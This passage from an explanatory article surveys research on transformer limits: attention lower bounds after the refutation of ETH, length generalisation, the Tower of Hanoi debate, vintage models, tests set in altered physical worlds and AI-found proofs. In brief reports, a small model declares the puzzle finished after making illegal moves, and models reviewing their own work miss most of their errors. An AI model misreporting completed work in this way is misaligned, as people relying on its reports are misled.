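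Attention can in turn solve the orthogonal vectors problem. The queries are the vectors in the first list multiplied by −β, and the vectors in the second list are both the keys and the values. Each score is then −β times the number of positions where both vectors have a 1, so orthogonal pairs score highest. The dot product of the attention output with the original query is a weighted average of these counts. Huang and Chen show that it exceeds the smallest count by at most (ln n)/β. For n = 1,000,000 vectors and β = 30, the excess is at most 0.46, so rounding gives the smallest count exactly. A much faster algorithm for attention would therefore give a much faster one for orthogonal vectors.

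But a fast algorithm for formulas doesn't help with an arbitrary list of a million vectors, because the list need not come from a short formula. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the orthogonal vectors conjecture is still open and that nobody knows how to use the new algorithms to refute it. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde also proved a quadratic lower bound for attention under the strong hypothesis. Because that hypothesis is false, neither their bound nor Alman and Song's holds as originally stated, but both can be proved from the orthogonal vectors conjecture instead.

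### What lost support

The lower bounds for attention have lost one of the reasons to believe them. Before October, a fast algorithm for attention would have refuted a famous hypothesis about logic. Now the main reason to expect that no such algorithm exists is that nobody has found a fast one for orthogonal vectors. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that the consequences of the two hypotheses can still be true even though the hypotheses failed. For example, the new algorithms don't give a faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT requires too many extra variables.

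Theorists are looking for replacements for ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) reject a Wired headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". They return to a hypothesis from 1990, equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(v^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, and many old lower bounds still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents.

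This older hypothesis is too weak to support the bounds for attention. An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in n^1.5 steps would let us solve formulas with v variables in about 2^(0.75v) steps, which would not contradict the older hypothesis. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) therefore uses a different hypothesis, about formulas whose brackets grow with the number of variables, to recover the hardness of orthogonal vectors.

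Recent refutations are a reason to hold all such conjectures less firmly. Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote up the shortest-paths algorithm together with one that finds three numbers summing to zero in about n^1.9992 steps, where theorists had conjectured that n² was essentially the best possible. Gasarch suggests n^1.5 as the new conjectured limit, though AI may find a way to beat that too. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (November 2026) refuted another conjecture. Its introduction describes such hypotheses as markers of "the current frontier of our algorithmic knowledge" rather than dogmas. It is sensible to read the lower bounds for attention the same way.

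Chukhin proves, without relying on any unproven hypothesis, that circuits of fixed depth made of AND, OR and NOT gates need nearly n² gates to solve orthogonal vectors once the vectors are long enough. This rules out one broad type of shortcut, but it doesn't cover ordinary programs, which can count and add in ways these circuits can't.

The refutation also has no direct practical effect on solving formulas. An asymptotic algorithm, like an asymptotic limit, may matter only for inputs far larger than any that occur in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms.

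Faster attention algorithms exist under other conditions. Huang and Chen give one for vectors of a fixed length d, whose running time grows roughly as n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)). This is nearly linear for d = 2 or 3, and about n^1.33 for d = 4 or 5. Attention heads in real models often use d = 128, which gives an exponent of about 1.97. For a million tokens, that would be about 1.5 times faster than n^2, and the smaller factors that the formula leaves out could easily cancel the speedup.

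Developers can also avoid the lower bound by changing the task. The bound applies to algorithms that must closely approximate standard attention on every input. It doesn't cover a model that attends to only some of the earlier tokens, or an approximation that only needs to work well on typical text. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a model is good enough.

### How to test a formal model

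A formal model helps explain a system's failures if it predicts them before anyone runs the experiment. The prediction should be about a task with a known right answer and state how performance changes with the quantity in the theorem, such as the number of layers or the input length. The prediction also needs a comparison whose result could count against the theory.

The five cups could provide such a test. Suppose researchers train networks of different depths to give the final order without writing any steps. If the networks learn to combine swaps in pairs, and each round of combining takes three layers, then 6 layers can handle 4 swaps, 12 layers can handle 16, and 18 layers can handle 64. If the longest list the networks can handle grows with depth in roughly this way, that supports the theory that depth is the obstacle. If they all fail at the same length, the obstacle is probably something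 else.

A second task could help distinguish explanations based on depth from those based on sensitivity. In this task, the five cups sit on a turntable, and each swap is replaced by an instruction to turn it by some number of places. In both tasks, changing any one instruction changes the answer, so a theory based on sensitivity predicts that both are hard to learn. But the turntable's final position depends only on the sum of the turns, which a TC0 circuit can calculate, so a theory based on depth predicts that only the swaps are hard. If the networks fail on both tasks, the depth limit can't be the whole explanation.

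By this standard, a wrong answer to a small problem is no evidence for Sikka and Sikka's theorem. Multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices takes 8,000 multiplications, while the Llama model they measured does more than six billion operations per token. If it gets the product wrong, it didn't run out of computing time. A better test would give the same model larger and larger matrices under three conditions: with a fixed number of tokens for its answer, with enough tokens to write out its working, and with permission to run code. If the limit also applies to agents, accuracy should collapse at about the same matrix size in all three.

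## Do models learn procedures or shortcuts?

Making a problem larger is also the usual way to test whether a model has learned a general procedure or a shortcut that happens to fit its training examples. If a network trained on sums of up to ten digits has learned to add and carry, it should also manage twenty digits. If it has only learned what the answers tend to look like, its accuracy should collapse at eleven or twelve digits. Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for success on problems longer than any in the training data.

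Small risks of error compound over the steps of even a correct procedure, so a gradual fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is using a shortcut. A drop from perfect accuracy at 50 steps to chance accuracy at 60 would suggest one much more strongly. Another test is to change the form of the problem. A procedure for decoding ciphers should work as well on rare ciphers as on popular ones, but *Embers of Autoregression* found that GPT-4 did worse on the rare ones.

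### Programs that a transformer can run

Theorists can't predict which tasks will generalise without a description of what is simple for a transformer. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) provides one with RASP, a small programming language whose instructions mirror the parts of a transformer layer. A "select" instruction picks which positions each position reads from, as attention does, and an "aggregate" instruction averages the values there. For example, a program can calculate the share of As in "banana" by selecting all six letters at every position and averaging the list 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which gives one half. Other instructions work on each position separately. RASP has no loops because a transformer can't repeat its layers as often as an input requires.

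RASP describes what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, but some RASP programs are very hard to learn. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) therefore restrict it to a version called RASP-L. RASP-L programs use only small whole numbers. They can compare two positions or move to the next one, but they can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. The researchers conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training examples.

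For example, a model can copy a string with no repeated symbols, such as "c a d b", by finding the symbol it has just written in the original and writing the one that follows. This method fails on "a b a a b" because either letter may follow an "a", so the model has to keep track of its position. Models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols without repeats copied such strings of 50 symbols perfectly, while models trained on strings with repeats failed on longer ones. Models could also sort a list, find its most frequent symbol and count from one number to another on inputs longer than those in training. On parity and ordinary addition, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five tokens longer than in training.

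The researchers then changed the tasks, a stronger test of the conjecture than sorting known results into easy and hard. In 381 + 619, a carry passes through every column, so a model that writes the answer from left to right has to work out the whole chain before it writes the first digit. Writing the lowest digit first, with labels to mark matching columns, allows a much shorter RASP-L program. Most models trained in this format on numbers of more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. With labels but the usual digit order, models failed on such sums unless their training data included many long carries. Models also generalised on parity when they wrote out a running tally. But a scratchpad made results worse for finding the most frequent symbol, as the conjecture predicted, because its steps were harder to compute in RASP-L than the answer.

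### Programs that count

Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses C-RASP, a related language precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program counts how many positions so far have some property, then adds, subtracts or compares the counts. To check whether a string contains "ab", it marks every "b" that comes right after an "a" and tests whether there is at least one mark.

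Some tasks that are trivial for an ordinary program are impossible in C-RASP. One is to name the last letter before the final run of blanks in a string of As, Bs and blanks. An ordinary program needs only one variable. C-RASP can't do it because counts show how many of each letter there are but not which came last, and the blanks may stretch back further than any fixed distance. Parity is also impossible in C-RASP.

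The main theorem concerns an idealised learner that picks roughly the simplest transformer that is right on every input up to half the transformer's maximum input length. If a C-RASP program solves the task and the maximum length is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on the longer inputs too. This is because only finitely many algorithms are as simple as the correct one, and each wrong algorithm fails on some input. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure for each wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain. The theorem does not specify that length. Real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs and may not find the simplest solution.

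Even so, the theory predicted the results of real training well. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. The training strings had up to 50 symbols and the test strings up to 150. They wrote C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer strings only on the 13 languages with programs.

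Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an exact test for whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. Of two similar languages they tested, the one containing all strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" has a program, but the one built from "ab" and "aabb" does not. The reason involves a running score that rises by one for each "a" and falls by one for each "b". In the first language, a block that drops from 0 to −1 must also drop to −2 exactly once, so a program can check that the two kinds of drop are equally common whenever the score returns to zero. In the second language, a block may or may not climb to 2. The illegal block "aababb" climbs to 2 twice, but if an "ab" comes before it, the totals match those of a legal string. Transformers' accuracy on longer strings also differed sharply between the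 two languages.

They repeated the experiment with 125 languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages with a C-RASP program and fell quickly on the others. The main results show the best of several successful runs for each language, using the network size that did best on the longest strings. This selection overstates how reliably an ordinary training run would succeed, but it makes the failures more convincing, since even the best runs failed. The networks were also small, and every task needed only a fixed amount of memory.

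### Longer chains of thought

A chain of thought lets a transformer express any efficient algorithm, but training on short chains might not produce a model that continues correctly on long ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such training can produce one for one family of tasks. Each problem lists instructions such as "b is a, turned by two places" and "c is b, turned by one place", and the model writes down the value of each variable in turn. At every step it has to find the right instruction and the latest value, then apply the instruction to that value. In the proof, the model learns to apply instructions by training on one-step problems and to find them by training on two-step problems.

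How far this generalises depends on the instructions. When exactly one instruction leads from any given position to any other, as with the turns of a turntable, the trained model can solve chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c were one half, a vocabulary of a million symbols would allow chains of about a thousand steps.

For arbitrary shuffles, the model generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length. Suppose it tracks one of the five cups in the shell game. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 24 move a cup from position 2 to position 4, so attending to the wrong instruction can still give the right answer. Attention therefore concentrates less sharply on the correct instruction, and in a long list the irrelevant ones together outweigh it. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that each further round of training on the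 model's own solutions can double the solvable length, up to the maximum the setting allows.

The proof covers a network with one layer, no information about positions and most of its attention weights fixed at zero. It also gives every variable its own name, so longer problems need a larger vocabulary. This growing vocabulary matters because Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* that with a fixed vocabulary, any chain of thought that C-RASP can describe solves only problems in TC0. Some weights can track the cups in writing at every length, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, the idealised learner has no guarantee of finding them from short examples. With an unlimited supply of labels for positions, the guarantee extends to every computer program. Real models have limited context windows, so a large but finite set of labels would be enough.

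Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues also change how the model records its work. If a transcript reads "x = 1, x = 0, x = 1", the model has to find the latest entry, which is the last-letter task that C-RASP can't do. If it reads "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1", the model only has to count, because there are more upward changes than downward ones and so x must be 1. The researchers trained transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 symbols. On parity, models that recorded changes generalised to 60 symbols, while models with an ordinary chain of thought failed. On shuffles of five objects, models with labels alone generalised to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further.

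### Multiplication from fragments

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, made the best-known case that language models rely on shortcuts. It treats a calculation as a graph of intermediate results. For 47 × 6, these include 7 × 6 = 42, the carried 4, and 4 × 6 + 4 = 28. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. A version of GPT-3 with extra training on multiplication was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Parts of a calculation's graph had appeared in the training data more often when models answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match subgraphs, reusing fragments of calculations they have seen without learning a general way to combine them.

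A model can get some digits of a product right by relying on familiar fragments of the calculation. The last digit of 437 × 628 depends only on 7 × 8, and the first digit depends mostly on the leading digits. The middle digits depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers, so a model that relies on fragments should get the first and last digits right and the middle ones wrong. But the link between familiar fragments and correct answers is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it seems, because a model with an imperfect procedure would also make fewer mistakes on steps that appeared more often in its training data.

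A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) showed in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* that the training method explained part of the failure. They trained GPT-2 Small, a much weaker model than GPT-4, to multiply with written steps, then gradually removed the steps until it gave the answer directly. It got up to 99% of products of two nine-digit numbers right. There are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of such numbers, so it can't have stored the products. This is evidence that the model learned a method that works on new numbers, but not that the method works on longer ones, because the test problems were no longer than the training problems. When a current assistant multiplies by running code, its correct products reveal little about what its weights have learned.

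### The Tower of Hanoi

The dispute moved to puzzles in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but models began to fail at around eight. On each puzzle, every reasoning model's accuracy dropped to nearly zero beyond some size. Close to that point, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

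To move n disks, the player must move the smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, then move the smaller ones back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves. The table uses an estimate of ten tokens per move. Its last column is illustrative and assumes that a model has a fixed risk of error at each move and solves the eight-disk puzzle half the time.

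| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 92% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.0015% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Below 10^−38 |

The token estimate comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, too few to list every move for 13 or more disks, so failure at those sizes is not evidence about reasoning. But most models failed before nine disks, with most of their tokens unused. Lawsen's first version attributed even these failures to the token limit, assuming that models wrote out the list of moves repeatedly while reasoning. After readers objected, the corrected version argued that models stopped early to keep their answers short. In someone else's replication, one model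 wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test involved only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook example that the models had probably seen many times. Still, the result shows that a model can state a correct procedure but fail to carry it out step by step. That would also explain why including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference.

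As the table shows, a steady error risk of about 0.27% per move can make accuracy collapse within a few disks. The collapse is therefore compatible with a model that follows the right procedure and sometimes slips. Other details fit this account less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, although the procedure is the same. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made 22 correct moves with seven disks and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and announced at move 63 that it had finished. Seven disks take 127 moves, while six take 63. This is a single transcript, but neither a token limit nor a decision to save space explains it.

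Lawsen pointed out a flaw in River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. For four or more pairs, Apple's researchers used a boat with three seats. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition for a solution: the boat must hold at least four people, or the number of pairs must be at most 2k − 1, where k is the number of seats. With three seats, six or more pairs can't cross, so a model got zero for not solving a puzzle that had no solution.

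But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, while it could produce more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Output length can't explain this difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so models may have trained on few of them. Lawsen points out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles require a search. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty of the same four puzzles to how local the effect of each move is, how many moves are available, and how fast the solution grows.

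We can't infer much about the best models of late 2026 from the puzzle sizes at which the models Apple tested failed. Today's agents succeed at long software tasks, but they can test their work as they go, so we can't tell from their success how many moves they could make by hand without an error.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

A model can also predict well without learning the rule researchers expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. The planets obeyed Newton's law of gravity, in which the force falls with the square of the distance. The model learned to predict a planet's next positions very accurately from its past ones.

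To test whether the model had learned Newton's law, the researchers gave it a little extra training on a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined how it extended this to new cases. They call this an inductive bias probe. A model that already represented the law should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted forces poorly, and the researchers found no single formula that fitted its predictions. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese press report on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, the model produced a different incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

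One objection is that predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the force. Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. By Kepler's third law, a planet four times as far from the sun takes eight times as long to go round. A model can learn this pattern without representing that the sun's pull is one-sixteenth as strong at that distance. Training rewarded only correct positions, so the model may have learned a general method, different from Newton's, for predicting orbits.

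The probe could also miss knowledge that the network already has, because extra training changes the weights and a few examples may not be enough to connect that knowledge to a new task. A positive result would therefore have been stronger evidence than this negative one. Moreover, a single law of gravity is most useful to a model that also has to predict tides and falling apples, and this model was trained on neither. The experiment is a good reason not to conclude from accurate predictions alone that a model has learned a physical law, but it can't show what a model trained on physics textbooks has learned.

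### From small networks to frontier models

Small transformers trained from scratch learn procedures that work far beyond the training lengths on some tasks and shortcuts that soon fail on others. On regular languages, C-RASP predicts which will happen better than any earlier theory. How hard a task looks to people doesn't explain the failures, since the models fail even at naming the last letter in a string.

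Some of these weaknesses persist in much larger models. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on shuffles and nested logical formulas. Examples in the prompt that labelled each position generally improved accuracy, especially on longer problems. In another test, the models had to give the final value of variables in code without writing any steps. All three did much better when comments recorded each change, such as "1 -> 0". Labels and comments would also help a person, so their benefit might be unrelated to C-RASP, but the theory did predict which changes to the prompt would help.

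The evidence about frontier models is much less direct. Their training data is secret, so outsiders can't tell which lengths or forms of a problem are new to them. The products built on these models also often run code. The puzzle experiments suggest that the reasoning models of 2025 could state correct procedures for some tasks but carried them out unreliably, and probably less reliably when the task was unfamiliar. To test a current model, researchers could disguise a puzzle with new names and rules, switch off the model's tools, keep the answer well within the token limit and measure the error rate per move. If the error rate stays the same as the puzzle grows, the model is probably following a procedure. If the rate jumps just beyond the puzzle sizes that are common on the web, the model is more likely to be using a shortcut.

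## Can models produce ideas that their training data lacks?

Language models constantly write things that nobody has written before, such as the product of two random nine-digit numbers. People who deny that models can produce new ideas mean something more demanding, such as a concept or premise that existing texts neither contain nor imply. Vishal Misra and the Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy have each argued that language models can't produce such ideas.

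### What Misra and Zahavy rule out

Misra claims that models move through the patterns in their training data but don't create new ones. On the a16z Podcast, he said that "creating new dots" would take an architectural advance. A single example could refute the claim, such as a transformer trained only on older physics that proposed general relativity without hints. One model's failure to do so would be only weak evidence for the claim, which covers every model of the current kind.

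Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, divides reasoning into three kinds, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Suppose that rain makes streets wet. Deduction is applying this rule to a rainy day and concluding that the street is wet. Induction is inferring the rule from many rainy days and wet streets. Abduction is guessing the cause of a surprising wet street, or inventing a new rule that would explain it. Zahavy accepts that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but considers them "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that science requires.

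The main example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity had only one known failure, a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to find a new theory by induction, and that he couldn't have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. A current model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from those axioms, but Einstein found the axioms by imagining physical situations in thought experiments. Zahavy therefore proposes connecting language models to realistic simulations of the physical world.

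The data were less scarce than this suggests. As Zahavy notes, Eötvös had shown to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. In Newton's theory, this is a coincidence. Suppose a theory allowed the ratio of the two masses to take any value between 0 and 2 with equal probability. The chance of a ratio within a billionth of 1 would be one in a billion. Eötvös's result is therefore a billion times more likely under a theory that requires the masses to be equal, which amounts to about 30 bits of evidence. Zahavy's argument is stronger as a reason to doubt that a model would think of Einstein's premise, which is also the open question about Misra's claim.

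Models clearly perform everyday abduction, inferring a cause from a surprising result, as when a coding agent reads an error message and guesses which line caused it. Zahavy's claim must therefore be about new rules. A text-only model would refute the claim if it stated a premise that nobody had given it, and that premise explained a surprising result and led to predictions that experiments confirmed. A proof from standard axioms would not refute it, however difficult.

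### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This has become known as the Einstein test.

In a more detailed version, developers submit their system, and a committee of experts then chooses a past breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The testers describe the unsolved problems of the time without pointing to the facts that later proved crucial. The system may ask for experiments, and the testers supply any result that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it. A system that passes could then try to make new discoveries from everything known today.

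In 1907, Einstein published the idea at the heart of general relativity, that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy considers this the decisive jump, and a model trained on text up to 1911 could have read about it. The model would still have to do years of difficult mathematics, but Zahavy thinks a model could do that part. A test of the jump itself therefore needs a training cutoff before 1907.

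A model's failure is also hard to interpret without a human comparison, because nearly all of the thousands of physicists who had access to the literature of 1911 would have failed the test too.

### Models that have read only old text

Several projects have trained "vintage" models, which learn only from historical text. Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* uses text from before 1900, which excludes both of Einstein's theories. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It was the largest vintage model they knew of in April 2026.

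Researchers tested whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, a language from the 1990s. The prompt contained a few Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example.

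In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and the model had to write the decoder, which it did by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the model had 100 attempts, so luck is a serious alternative explanation. A model that merely copied the encoder, but got that sign wrong in 2% of its copies, would have an 87% chance of producing a correct decoder at least once in 100 attempts. The share of attempts that succeeded would be more informative than a single success.

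The filter on talkie's training data evidently missed some later documents. When a user asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed several New Deal laws. This hardly affects the Python test unless those documents contained code, but it would cast doubt on any apparent rediscovery of ideas from the 1930s, such as those in Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

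If talkie discovered nothing, that would be weak evidence too, because the cause might be poor training data. Levine and colleagues measured the effect of the data by training a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 only halved the gap. They suspect that errors in the scanned text and differences in its subject matter explain much of the rest.

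Old text is also scarce. Developers have trained large modern models on 15 trillion tokens or more, over 50 times as many as talkie had. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model made no great discoveries in physics, although its training data included modern textbooks. If a vintage model of similar ability fails to find relativity, the most likely explanation is that it is too weak. Researchers could check this by giving the vintage model and its twin problems that neither has seen. If both fail, the age of the text does not explain the failure.

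### Physics that nobody has taught them

Another approach is to test the strongest available models on worlds with different laws of physics. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro plain descriptions of events in three such worlds. In one, a block moves at full speed the instant a steady pull begins.

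Each model had to work out the rules, restate them precisely, use them to predict new situations and review its own work. Each stage took place in a new session, where the model received only its earlier written answers. Each model had five trials per world. A trial passed only if the model succeeded at the first three stages and, in two of the worlds, if its rules were also well organised.

| World | Its rule | Trials passed |
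|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A push sets a body's speed, not its acceleration | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | Bodies move towards their natural places | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second | 0 of 15 |

The pass rate for the first world understates how often the models found its rule. Claude and GPT-5.5 found it in all ten of their trials, but Claude failed two because it restated the rules badly, and GPT-5.5 failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or poorly structured. Gemini found the rule only once and reverted to the familiar F = ma in its other four trials.

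In Decay World, the models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong amount, because they reverted to ordinary physics. For example, the height of a bounce ordinarily depends on the square of the ball's speed. A model that applied this relation to a 1% drop in speed would predict that the bounce drops by 2%, but under Decay World's rule it drops by 1%. The models were also poor at noticing their own mistakes. In every world, they reported no error in at least two thirds of their reviews of work that contained one.

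These results count against a strong version of Zahavy's claim, because two of the models reliably stated a premise that appeared nowhere in their prompts. They are less convincing as evidence that the models invented the premise, because the idea that force produces speed is a well-known misconception among physics students, and the models had surely read about it. Zhang also chose observations that pointed to the rule, whereas Einstein had to work out which facts mattered. The failures in Decay World are just as hard to interpret, since a person who knew the rule might also slip back into ordinary physics from habit.

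### The theorems of 2026

In mathematics, researchers no longer need to build an artificial world to give models problems that nobody has solved. The best-known results from the autumn of 2026 are the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. According to Aaronson, OpenAI also showed that the number of steps the fastest possible algorithm needs to multiply two n × n matrices grows essentially as n^2.25.

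No training set contained these proofs, because they didn't exist yet. Models can therefore do more than repeat or lightly edit what they have read. This doesn't settle whether the proofs contain new ideas, which one can judge only by looking at how they work.

One of the easiest to explain concerns colouring an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the smallest possible number of colours was between four and seven. According to *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026), Aubrey de Grey raised the lower bound to five in 2018 by finding a set of 1,581 points that can't be coloured with four colours, and Jaan Parts later reduced the set to 509 points. When OpenAI's model raised the lower bound to six, Gasarch assumed that it had searched for a larger set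 of points.

It had taken a different route, through "measurable" colourings, in which every colour covers a region with a well-defined area. Areas allow reasoning with averages. Suppose red covers a share d of the plane, and someone randomly drops a triangle with one-unit sides. Each corner lands on red with probability d, so the average number of red corners is 3d. At most one corner can be red, so d is at most a third, and the plane needs at least three colours. With stronger methods, Falconer proved in 1981 that a measurable colouring needs at least five.

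These arguments did not apply to colourings in general, because an arbitrary colouring can scatter its colours so that they have no well-defined area. OpenAI's proof first shows that if any colouring with five colours works, then so does one that meets a weaker version of the measurability condition. It then shows that no such colouring exists, so the plane needs at least six colours. Averaging arguments like the one with the triangle can't complete the second step alone, because five colours need to cover only 20% of the plane each, and Croft found a pattern in 1967 that covers about 23% without containing two points one unit apart.

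Measurable colourings were an old idea, as Gasarch points out, but using a weak form of them to prove something about all colourings was new. Gasarch calls this a clear case in which searching had reached its limits and the problem needed a new approach, which OpenAI found.

This proof also blurs Zahavy's line between deduction and abduction. Checking a proof is pure deduction, but finding one means proposing intermediate statements that nobody has supplied. The model had to guess that every colouring leads to a weakly measurable one, and that this would be useful, before it could prove either step. That resembles a small abductive jump. The remaining difference is that a proof checker can confirm a mathematical statement in minutes, while an experiment to test a new law of physics may be years away.

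### Luck, knowledge or judgement

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers tried to explain which problems the models could solve. He had noticed that the most famous AI results so far were mostly counterexamples, such as an object that a conjecture says can't exist. He doubted that models have a special talent for counterexamples, partly because the category is so hard to define. For example, the theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes has almost the same logical form as a famous 1981 counterexample in geometry.

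Later counts support this doubt. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21%, among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release.

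Gowers suggested that the models succeed because they can draw on a great deal of mathematical knowledge and try many approaches that fail. People, by contrast, can sense which approaches are worth pursuing. Experts were often amazed by a solution at first, then decided that a specialist with a small hint could have found it. In Gowers's conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, the model repeatedly wrote that it had reduced a problem to a narrower question, sometimes five times in a row without obvious progress.

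The October results are hard to attribute to brute force alone. Leech and colleagues report that each took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which they estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. If a proof requires 20 decisions with three options each, there are about 3.5 billion possible paths, so even 20 million tokens would be less than one per path. A model that finds the right path must be discarding most of the wrong ones early, or recognising the right one from similar proofs. However, OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and fully or partly solved only 9% of them. It may have solved some of these because its first guesses happened to be good.

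Gowers proposed a test of whether models had moved past this style. The models would have to find a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which is about how many points one can choose from a certain grid without three in a line. That proof greatly improved on earlier results. Its method was unlike anything Gowers had considered, and other mathematicians rushed to use it.

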